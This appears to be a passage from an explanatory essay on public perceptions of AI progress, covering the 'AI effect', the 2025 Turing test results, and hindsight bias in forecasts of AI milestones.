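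Adults under 30 were much more pessimistic, with 48% expecting AI to harm society over the same period. Perhaps people who met chatbots in childhood will always worry less, which would be a cohort effect. Or perhaps 16-year-olds worry less because they aren't yet looking for work, and will be just as pessimistic at 25. Common Sense Media (2026) has begun a series of studies that will question new groups of children and teenagers in later years. Comparing 13-year-olds in 2026 with 13-year-olds in 2030 could hold age constant, but the studies would still have to separate the effect of being born later from the effect of events between those years.

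### Between living and lifeless

Children may also classify talking machines differently from adults. Peter Kahn, who interviewed the children in Houston about pollution, studied this with colleagues in an experiment published in 2012. They introduced 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 to Robovie, a humanoid robot that chatted and played a game with them for about 15 minutes. Hidden operators controlled what it said. An adult then interrupted the game and ordered the robot into a closet. The robot protested that this was unfair and said it was afraid of the dark.

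In interviews afterwards, most of the children said that Robovie was intelligent, had feelings, could be a friend and deserved fair treatment. But they also thought that people could buy and sell it, and that it had no right to vote or be paid. When the researchers asked whether it was alive, more than a third of the children would not say yes or no, and some placed it in between.

Kahn and his colleagues suggest that social robots may belong to a new category, neither living nor lifeless. They compare it to orange, which people see as its own colour and not as a mixture of red and yellow. If children who grow up with such robots acquire this category early, they may not be troubled at all, as many adults are, by the question of whether a robot is a someone or a something.

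The experiment can't show that this will happen. A child who calls a robot "in between" may have a new concept, or may just be unsure after fifteen minutes with something strange. Children who live with talking machines for years might settle on "lifeless". The 15-year-olds were less inclined than the younger children to see Robovie as a social being with a mind. This could mean that children grow out of the idea, or that those born later hold it more strongly. The researchers questioned every age group at about the same time, so their results fit either explanation.

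### What newcomers can question

The fisheries research suggests that it is useful to keep the "foot in the past" that Prensky mocked digital immigrants for having. A pupil who has always had a chatbot may notice that her classmates cheat, because she sees it happen, but she can't notice the loss of a skill that she and her friends never had.

Newcomers have a different advantage in that they can question old arrangements they never agreed to. Adams imagined a future schoolchild who learns about twentieth-century television and asks, appalled, whether people could really only sit there and watch. Adams's own generation had accepted this for decades. Frand's student similarly asked why he had to rewrite a web page. He may have been asking out of laziness, but it was also a fair question about the purpose of the exercise.

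Young people don't always use this freedom to demand more technology. Bennett and colleagues found that students were not pressing for more of it in class. Some disliked their school's limits on internet use but accepted that the school had a duty to protect them. Young adults' pessimism about AI is also hard to reconcile with the idea that growing up with a technology leads people to accept it.

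A new generation is therefore likely to notice some dangers more readily than others. Its members can object to a harm they feel themselves, such as loneliness or a shortage of first jobs, even if it has existed all their lives. They are much less likely to notice a gradual loss that began before they were born, unless they learn about it from an older person or a good record.

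## The AI effect: why solved problems stop being called AI

The AI effect is the tendency to decide, once a machine can do a task, that the task never took intelligence or that the program isn't AI. AI researchers have complained about this since the 1970s, and Danny Hillis later made a similar point about technology in general, calling it everything that doesn't work yet. Symbolic mathematics is an early example. AI researchers once aimed to make computers factorize polynomials and differentiate functions, and they succeeded so thoroughly that the subject moved into the study of algorithms, as O'Toole explains in *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore* (2024).

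### Fifty years of the same joke

O'Toole, who researches the origins of quotations, has dated fifteen versions of the complaint. In the earliest, from 1971, Donald Michie credited his fellow researcher Bertram Raphael with calling AI a collective name for problems that nobody yet knew how to solve properly by computer. The most famous version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* quoted him as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. But Tesler writes in *Adages and Coinages* that he actually said, in about 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

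The two wordings make different claims. Hofstadter's version is about which problems go under the name of a research field. Tesler was talking about human pride. Many people, he explains, define humanity partly by an intelligence that they believe only humans have, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. (His preferred wording first appears on O'Toole's list in 2017, when the chess champion Garry Kasparov quoted it.)

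Also in 1979, the writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, critics said that it wasn't thinking. Wikipedia's *AI effect* quotes another passage in which she says that other fields absorbed the programs that worked, leaving AI researchers with the problems nobody could solve. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, thought this led outsiders to keep asking why AI made so little progress.

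By the 1980s the complaint had become an anonymous joke with several versions. In May 1982 it was that if a program is useful, it isn't AI, and by September it was that if you can understand how it works, it isn't AI. Today's language models would not count as AI by the first version, because they are useful, but would still count by the second, because nobody fully understands how they work.

The most common version today, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", is usually attributed to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s. The earliest attribution O'Toole could find dates from October 2011, just after McCarthy's death. Well-known books by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman have since repeated the attribution, all relying on the same 2012 article. McCarthy may have said the line, but "If it works, it isn't AI" had been circulating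 without his name since 1984.

Nearly all these remarks come from people in or close to AI research, who had an interest in complaining that outsiders undervalued it. They are good evidence that researchers felt slighted. Checking whether the researchers were right requires comparing what people said before and after particular achievements.

### A label, a sign and a definition

The AI effect covers three changes that can happen separately. One is that a program loses the label "AI", as navigation apps and film recommendations largely have. This is often harmless.

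A task can also stop being seen as a sign of intelligence. People once admired anyone who could multiply large numbers in their head, but since pocket calculators arrived, few would take this as proof of a powerful mind. People can still call a system AI when they don't see its abilities as a sign of intelligence. For example, almost everybody calls ChatGPT AI, including many who insist that it doesn't think.

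Finally, people can raise the standard for general intelligence. In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for a system that can understand, learn and act in many areas as flexibly as a person. Scientific American presents this as a response to machines' successes, since a system that had to be good at everything could not qualify just by winning at chess.

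The bar for AI started high, came down because machines kept failing, and went back up as they began to succeed, rather than rising steadily. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing wanted a machine that could answer questions on almost any subject, and in 1960 Herbert Simon predicted general, superhuman machine intelligence within ten years. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts how such ambitions vanished from textbooks when the early predictions failed. Patrick Winston's textbook of 1977 aimed to make computers more useful and to understand the principles behind intelligence. Elaine Rich's, six years later, defined AI as the study of how to make computers do things that people, for the moment, do better. (The magazine misprints "people" as "machines".) By Rich's definition, a task stops counting as AI once a computer does it better than people, even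 if no one is biased. The founders of the company DeepMind later helped to revive the older, grander goal under the name AGI.

### The charge of bias

People who complain about the AI effect usually mean that critics are being unfair. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Before any machine could do a certain task, people took doing it well as a sign of intelligence.
2. A machine now does it well.
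3. People now deny that doing it well is a sign of intelligence.
4. They have learned nothing in the meantime that would justify the change.

If all four premises hold, the critics have changed their criteria after machines met them. The computer scientist Michael Kearns has suggested that they do this because people subconsciously want to keep a special role for themselves in the universe. The columnist Fred Reed pointed to a double standard between humans and machines, writing that people would think him extremely bright if he beat the world chess champion.

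Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, because the way a machine does a task can teach people something about the task. A small calculation shows how. Imagine someone in 1980 wondering whether a future machine will have general ability (G), and planning to use champion-level chess (C) as a sign of it. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief,

odds of G after seeing C = odds of G before × P(C given G) / P(C given not G)

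Suppose she starts with a 10% chance of G, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks a machine with general ability would have a one in two chance of playing like a champion, and a machine without it only one in 200. The first chance is 100 times the second, so a chess victory would raise the odds to 100 to 9, or 92%. Then she learns that a program can play superbly by methods that are useless for anything else, and raises the one in 200 to one in four. The same victory now raises the odds only to 2 to 9, or 18%.

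She has learned that chess is a poor sign of general ability in machines, but she has not made general ability any harder to achieve. This also answers Reed, because we can rely on a person who beats the world champion to hold a conversation and find the way home, but we can't rely on a chess program to do either.

A weaker objection is that if we understand how a machine works, it isn't intelligent. The roboticist Rodney Brooks described how people react each time researchers work out a piece of intelligence by saying, "Oh, that's just a computation." By that reasoning, a complete theory of the brain would prove that people aren't intelligent either. A critic needs to say what the machine's method lacks, which for a chess program could be any use outside chess.

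### Deep Blue and the lesson of chess

In the book that made Tesler's remark famous, Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue later beat Kasparov, then the world champion, in May 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. Hofstadter's guess was wrong, and chess deserved to lose some of its standing as a sign of general intelligence.

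McCarthy stood to gain from calling the match a triumph for AI, but according to Wikipedia, he was disappointed. He saw Deep Blue as a brute-force machine with no deep understanding of the game. Although he criticized the AI effect in general, he did not think Deep Blue was a good example of it. Communications of the ACM similarly describes the techniques that succeeded at chess as having little relevance to other tasks and no plausible connection to human thought.

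Computer chess still mattered to chess players, who went on to prepare for their games with programs much stronger than Deep Blue. Whether a program is intelligent and whether it changes people's lives are separate questions.

### Image recognition, where the method did transfer

In 2015 a computer model classified the objects in photographs more accurately than humans were estimated to. Hardly anyone outside computer science had thought this took great intelligence, since a toddler can recognize a cat. The roboticist Hans Moravec had pointed out in 1988 that it was easier to make computers play draughts or do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. So the general public, at least, can't be accused of downgrading image recognition because computers had learned to do it. The main change was that people stopped calling it AI and came to think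 of it as a way to unlock a phone.

The defence that worked for chess doesn't work for image recognition. Deep Blue's methods did not lead to progress on other tasks, whereas the neural networks behind image recognition belonged to a family of tools that, in the words of Communications of the ACM, "exceeded expectations in one application after another". Within a few years related networks had mastered Go, predicted the shapes of proteins and learned to write. The lesson to take from chess was to ask whether a method would work elsewhere, so it was a mistake to dismiss the 2015 result as another narrow trick.

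### GPT-4.5 and the Turing test

Turing proposed that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which. In March 2025, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego published the first strong evidence of a machine passing this three-party test, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025).

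The researchers recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each judge used a split screen to chat with a human and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. The researchers published their hypotheses beforehand and analysed 1,023 games. They gave some of the AI models a persona, telling them to act like a shy, slightly nerdy 19-year-old who liked internet culture, used slang, left out full stops and mostly replied in fewer than five words. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as a check. The table gives the share of games in which judges took the AI for the human.

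| AI system | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Guessing would give 50% in every row. Judges identified ELIZA as the machine much more often than that, so they were not just guessing. With its persona, GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50% in both groups, so judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual human.

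The result depended on a persona, but Jones and Bergen argue that bad punctuation alone could hardly produce it, because in this version of the test a model has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying. They acknowledge that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and doesn't directly test intelligence. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were especially likely to be right when they picked a witness as the human because it did *not* know something. Turing had imagined judges asking about arithmetic and chess, but by 2025 answering such questions too well would have shown that a witness was a machine.

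#### Why few people cared

Scientific American reports that the 2025 result barely made the news, and attributes this to the shift in focus to AGI, which had made the Turing test seem irrelevant. Another possible reason is that similar results had already been published. A year and a half earlier, Jones and Bergen reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) that their best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of online games. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), judges talked to one partner at a time and took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans. The 2025 test was harder and its result more convincing, but a reader who had seen the 2024 title might reasonably have thought that a model had already passed.

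Experts had also objected to the Turing test long before GPT-4.5 passed it. Philosophers argued from the 1960s onwards that it might be too easy because human judges are easily fooled. Textbook authors dropped it in the 1970s and 1980s, when machines were still failing it badly. These people can't have changed their standards because GPT-4.5 passed. The charge of bias is more plausible for the general public, which, according to Communications of the ACM, went on equating AI with machines that could pass for human. But nobody seems to have surveyed the public in, say, 2015 about what they would conclude if a machine passed, so there is nothing to compare their indifference with.

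The Turing test measures how easily a machine can deceive someone in a short chat. This matters for fraud and propaganda even if the test has nothing to do with intelligence. Familiarity with AI seems to have offered little protection. In the 2023 study, people who knew more about language models were better at spotting them, but in 2025 neither such knowledge nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference across the two groups.

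### What people call essentially human

Tesler's explanation is that people protect their sense of being special. Two psychologists at Stanford, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, tested a similar idea after noticing how defensively people talked about AlphaGo, the program then beating the world's best Go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they listed ten human traits that AI seemed to share, such as using logic, using language and recognizing faces, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that most saw the traits this way.

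Santoro and Monin then had about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable abilities of trees, and rate how essential each trait is to being human. Those who read about AI gave the distinctive traits higher ratings. In a later experiment, simply mentioning that AI was advancing had the same effect. The researchers ran four experiments with nearly 5,000 people in all, including one to check whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

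They had also expected people to rate the shared traits as less essential, but after reading about AI, people considered logic and language just as essential to being human as before. This fits poorly with the strong version of Tesler's claim, in which people disown whatever a machine can do. Instead, people seem to have placed more value on the traits that AI doesn't share. Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, started from a similar idea, that people who are overtaken in one area compensate by valuing other human qualities more. They found that a human champion's defeat at Go threatened people's sense of humanity as rational and refined.

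Neither Simmons nor the researchers' own summary for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, reports how much people's views moved. With thousands of participants, even a slight shift can be statistically significant. The question was about being human, which is broader than intelligence.

Another experiment suggests that using AI may have a different effect from reading about it. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) asked people about two broad abilities, acting and feeling, before and after they saw a language model's responses. Afterwards, they rated themselves higher on both abilities but thought both were less unique to humans. If people were simply defending human uniqueness, they should have rated the abilities as more unique to humans. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT came out, and they wonder whether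 people who use such tools every day still feel threatened.

### The label comes back

The oldest form of the complaint, that successful programs lose the name AI, has become much less true. In the early 1990s, during one of the field's slumps, many researchers avoided the term because it put off funders and customers. Even in the 2010s, people who built neural networks preferred to say "machine learning". An article in Communications of the ACM calls the old name's later return surprising, because the computer industry usually invents new names to make old ideas exciting rather than reusing an old name for new technology. The article's explanation is that everyone knew "artificial intelligence" from films, whereas "large language model" sounded technical.

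By the mid-2020s companies were applying the AI label as widely as they could. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms for falsely claiming to use AI in certain ways. The saying "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" is no longer a reliable rule, since firms now risk fines to call their products AI.

Chatbots are the clearest case of the AI effect in reverse. In a 2021 book, the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge wrote that the scripted chatbots then common on the internet were not AI. Within about two years, most people used "AI" to mean chatbots. The newer chatbots were a different kind of program, but people called them AI because they worked.

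The term "AI" has spread, but its meaning has also shifted. A Communications of the ACM column reports that anyone who mentions AI at the columnist's university almost certainly means programs that generate text or pictures, while protein folding has slipped out of view. Gallup's finding that many Americans use AI products without saying so fits this shift. Older functions such as route planning can keep losing the label while newer ones gain it. The label still carries some risk for sellers, depending on the wording. Esade's *Not all AI is created equal* reports on a large consumer study in which calling a product a robot put people off much more than other AI labels did.

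### Whether people still discount what AI does

Experiments can test for discounting directly by keeping the work the same and changing only its supposed maker. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* did this with a representative sample of 709 Americans. The researchers showed each person two paintings, each randomly labeled as made by a human or an AI. People judged the first painting less creative and worth less money when it was labeled as AI-made. They also judged a second painting with a human label more creative when the first had an AI label than when it had a human one.

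Nobody here had learned anything new about painting, so the defence used for chess doesn't apply. But participants did think the AI paintings had taken less time to make. Many people value effort in art, and would also pay less for a picture that a human had made in a minute. Some of the discount may therefore come from a standard that people apply to humans and AI alike, and that AI does badly on.

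When researchers ask people about AI minds in general, the answers depend heavily on the question. In Stone's (2025) *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, 529 survey participants rated ChatGPT's capacity to think above that of infants and animals but below that of human adults. They rated its capacity to have experiences below that of everything except robots. Participants in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) were less generous. They placed AI systems between lifeless objects and ants for agency, which includes planning and acting, and thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. People may accept that a chatbot thinks in some sense but doubt that it can plan or act by itself.

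Stone also tested Brooks's idea that a program seems less magical once it is explained. Some participants read a news story that described language models in human terms, and others read one that described them as computation. Which story they read made no difference to their ratings. This result doesn't support the idea that calling a program "just computation" is enough to make people think less of it, though one short article is a weak test and many participants had probably heard both descriptions already.

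### Was the criterion stated first?

A practical way to tell honest revision from goalpost moving is to check whether the critic stated the criterion before the result came in. Hofstadter clearly did, in a prediction about chess that turned out to be wrong. So did the philosophers who rejected the Turing test when machines were still far from passing it. A critic who names a new requirement only after a machine has met the old one deserves more suspicion, but may still have a good reason.

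A columnist in Communications of the ACM tested ChatGPT on the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better by switching to the other closed door. ChatGPT explained this correctly. The columnist then changed a word or two to produce six versions in which switching would not help, and ChatGPT recommended switching every time, in one case to the open door with the goat behind it.

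This test was added after the first had been passed, but it was fair. The original puzzle appears many times in the text that language models learn from, so ChatGPT could have been repeating an answer, and anyone who understood the puzzle would also find the altered versions easy. A critic who sets such a test should give credit to a model that passes it. The same column expresses doubt that a program that writes one word at a time is likely to produce new ideas. Language models have since proved new theorems, so anyone who shared that doubt should now either say it was mistaken or explain why a new proof doesn't contain a new idea.

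Some criteria for thinking never change because no achievement could meet them. In USC Dornsife's *What It Means to Be Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a scholar argues that AI computes, whereas true thinking is biological. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *History of AI and Internet* wrote in June 2026 that language models compute and do not think, and that there is "no one home". These views may be right, but their holders would say the same of a machine that could run a company or design a weapon, so we can't use their judgement about thinking to assess how capable or dangerous a machine has become.

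A definition agreed in advance can also be too vague to settle whether a system meets it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition has financial consequences because Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology has been tied to it. Under terms announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether work that requires a body counts. If the panel answers those questions only after seeing the model, the losing side can accuse it of changing the standard.

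## Hindsight bias: why each advance looks obvious afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once known, as more foreseeable or inevitable than it seemed beforehand. Someone who gave AI almost no chance of winning a mathematics contest may sincerely feel, after it wins, that she had half expected it. She may also change her mind about what the win proves, as people do in the AI effect.

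Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into three parts. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is a belief about the world, that the outcome had to happen. Foreseeability is a belief about oneself, that one foresaw the outcome or could have. An investor who remembers betting against a company can still think that its success was inevitable. Roese and Vohs expect that people who think they knew an event would happen will usually also think it was inevitable, but they say that the evidence for this relationship is sparse.

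Memory distortion is similar to personal amnesia, except that people forget what they expected rather than what things used to be like. For example, a user may clearly remember that ChatGPT got sums wrong in 2022 but forget that she expected it to keep getting them wrong.

### The Gurkha war with four endings

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported the first experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account. For each of the other four groups, Fischhoff added a sentence presenting a different outcome as the real one, so three of those groups were given a false outcome. The table shows the results for 100 students, 20 in each group.

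| Outcome | Average estimate, no outcome given | Average estimate, this outcome given |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four different events. In every one, students who had read that an outcome happened thought it had been more likely than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who had read different outcomes also disagreed about which facts mattered. Those who believed that the British had beaten the Gurkhas considered it highly relevant that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won did not.

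These results don't yet prove that anyone made a mistake, because an outcome can teach people something about its causes. Suppose you draw balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, putting each one back. The first four draws give two of each colour and the fifth is blue. You were right to put the chance of blue at 50% before the fifth draw, and you are also right to put it a little higher now.

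Fischhoff therefore gave 80 other students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their average answers could be checked against those of students who really didn't know. The new group's estimates for the supposed outcome were still 9.2 points too high. When he asked another class to guess how uninformed students had answered, the error was 8.7 points. People could not set aside what they had just learned, and they assumed others would have seen it too.

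### Misremembered forecasts of Nixon's trips

Those students had to imagine not knowing the outcome. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), a report that became a journal article the following year, tested whether people remember forecasts they really made. In 1972, before President Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, the researchers asked students at two Israeli universities to give probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once, or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. Weeks or months after each trip, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their forecasts, or to work them out again if they had forgotten. They then asked which events the students thought had happened.

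For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, although the difference could just about be due to chance. For events that had not happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities, which is not clearly different from half.

Many events had gone against the students' predictions. The students believed that about 10% of the events they had called impossible had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But hardly any of the events they remembered rating below 30% had happened. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, part of the CIA, finds that this fits the experience of intelligence analysts, who rarely seem very surprised by the events they follow.

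Hindsight bias also affects forecasts that people care about. PsyBlog's *Hindsight Bias* describes a study of entrepreneurs whose businesses failed. They had put their chances of success at 77.3% on average beforehand, but afterwards they remembered saying 58.8%.

### How large the bias is

Hindsight bias is modest on average, though popular accounts often make it sound overwhelming. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely, which it described as small. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average gap of 0.39 standard deviations between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a gap of about 0.35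 standard deviations. With a gap of 0.39, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't.

Both teams found larger hindsight bias effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are more like AI milestones.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a clear bias of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they combined all their comparisons. The third attempt, from 2024, also failed, but the wording of its summary is almost identical to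 Seda and colleagues' description of their result, so the two may share data. The bias is probably real, because many other studies have found it, but we can't assume it is large in any particular case.

### When an outcome stays surprising

Even a shocking result can produce hindsight bias, though this seems to depend on whether people can explain it. A surprise sends people looking for an explanation, and Roese and Vohs conclude that finding a coherent one can make the bias stronger than usual. In Fischhoff's experiments, too, learning of an outcome raised people's estimates of its likelihood more when it had seemed less likely beforehand.

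If a person finds no explanation for an event, she may take her confusion as evidence that she could never have predicted it. Hindsight bias then shrinks. It can even reverse, so that she remembers her forecast as further from the truth than it was. In several experiments that Roese and Vohs review, people had to give either two or ten reasons for what had happened. Those who gave ten showed less bias, apparently because ten reasons were hard to find and the difficulty made the outcome seem less predictable.

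Fischhoff and Beyth accidentally found the reverse of hindsight bias in one class. About 60% of the students remembered the probabilities they had given to events that did not happen as higher than they were. Nixon's trips had produced fewer concrete results than many observers expected, and the researchers suggest that these students remembered their surprise at this and exaggerated their earlier hopes.

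Pride also affects how predictable an event seems afterwards. After failing, people tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, whereas bystanders to an election or a football match like to say that they knew. An executive whose AI product causes harm may therefore remember the harm as less predictable than it seemed beforehand, while a commentator who writes about it afterwards may remember it as more predictable.

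In Wilson and Gilbert's model of adaptation, people also lose interest in an event once they have explained it. A convincing explanation of why a chatbot can now do something may therefore make the achievement seem less exciting and, in retrospect, more inevitable, even if the explanation is wrong.

### Learning from an outcome

Roese and Vohs separate useful hindsight from bias by asking what a person applies it to. If an X-ray shows a tumour, a doctor should use it to decide on treatment today. It would be unfair to use it to conclude that another doctor should have spotted the tumour on an earlier X-ray that looked normal. Bernstein and colleagues' *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) discusses a real case of this sort. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of experts to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed about 300 people. (An appeal court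 acquitted the scientists two years later.)

Hindsight bias may partly be a side effect of learning, since new knowledge changes the store of facts people use to reconstruct what they used to think. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which people estimated quantities and then learned some of the real values. They remembered their original estimates as more accurate than they had been, but they also made better estimates for new items.

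This may be why hindsight bias is so hard to prevent. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently. When doctors had to give a reason for each rival diagnosis, their hindsight bias shrank but did not disappear. However, Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller overall in studies that tried to reduce it.

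### What forecasters expected of AI

Claims about what people expected of AI are easiest to check when people wrote their forecasts down. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and others "superforecasters" with proven records of accurate prediction. They had incentives to argue well and spent four months in discussion (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI had achieved by mid-2025.

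| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

One unlikely result doesn't prove that a forecaster was wrong, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, though not four times as strong, since a single misjudgment about the pace of AI could have caused them all. Forecasters had made the same mistake in 2021, when, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they thought models were very unlikely to reach the 50.3% they later scored on the MATH benchmark.

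The tournament's participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so a general reluctance to predict change can't explain their errors about AI.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of more recent forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Although he had been more optimistic about AI's abilities than most people, he predicted in August 2025 that models would solve only 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September, close to the 97% he had expected in 2030. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher thought that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had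 given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Other forecasts were more accurate. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July, so the forecast was off by months rather than decades. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. Todd thinks his revenue forecast may have been too high.

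Some people got FrontierMath right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, when the actual figure was 40.7%. Todd's forecast was lower, even though it was for a year later. The same survey's forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. "Almost everyone underestimated it" fairly summarizes many forecasts, but it could be as inaccurate as "everyone saw it coming" as a memory of what each person expected.

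Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often chose forecasts between the new trend and the old one. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He gave both explanations after the event, so they could be products of hindsight. But he applied them to later forecasts, which he says were more accurate, and that is good evidence that he learned from his errors.

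### Whether people misremember what they expected

All these records show that many forecasters were wrong about AI. They don't show whether people now misremember what they expected, and no study seems to have tested this directly. To test it, researchers would need recorded forecasts and would have to ask the same people to recall them after the outcome, as with Nixon's trips. The tournament's participants would be ideal, because researchers could ask each of them today what chance they had given to olympiad gold.

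The closest study is *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which surveyed AI researchers in 2019, including 49 who had also forecast human-level AI in an earlier survey. Those 49 researchers' forecasts had not changed significantly. But they gave new forecasts without being asked to recall their earlier ones, so the study can't show whether they remembered what they had said.

The only other evidence is personal impressions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* says it "can be hard to remember now" how normal it was to dismiss language models when ChatGPT came out. The writer remembers it himself, though, and can't know how many others have forgotten.

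The general research makes some misremembering likely. Olympiad gold may look inevitable to someone who knows the result, because it now has an easy explanation. Computers can check many mathematical answers, so models can practise on them by themselves. But those answers were just as easy to check in 2022, when the superforecasters gave gold a 2.3% chance. On the other hand, people who were publicly wrong about AI may prefer to remember that nobody could have known, and those who have found no explanation may remember more surprise than they felt. Without a test, we can't tell which tendency is more common.

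### How a false memory shrinks the lesson

A calculation with invented numbers shows why misremembering would matter. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster gave AI a 5% chance of olympiad gold by 2025. She thought there was a 5% chance that AI was entering a period of fast progress, in which case gold would have a 60% chance. If progress stayed slow, as she expected, gold would have a chance of only 2.1%. Together these make her forecast:

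0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.021 ≈ 0.05

AI then wins gold. By Bayes' rule, her belief in fast progress should become

P(fast given gold) = P(fast) × P(gold given fast) / P(gold) = 0.03 / P(gold)

The last term, P(gold), is her original forecast. If she looks it up, she finds 5%, and her belief in fast progress rises from 5% to 60%. If she misremembers it as 40%, she thinks she half expected the medal, and her belief rises only to 7.5%.

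But her old forecasting method stays the same, and it still gives any equally difficult achievement a 2.1% chance if progress is slow. The table shows what she would predict for the next one.

| | Uses the recorded forecast | Uses the false memory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance she thinks she gave to gold | 5% | 40% |
| How surprising gold seems | 1 in 20 | 2 in 5 |
| Belief in fast progress after gold | 60% | 7.5% |
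| Forecast for the next, equally hard achievement | 37% | 6% |

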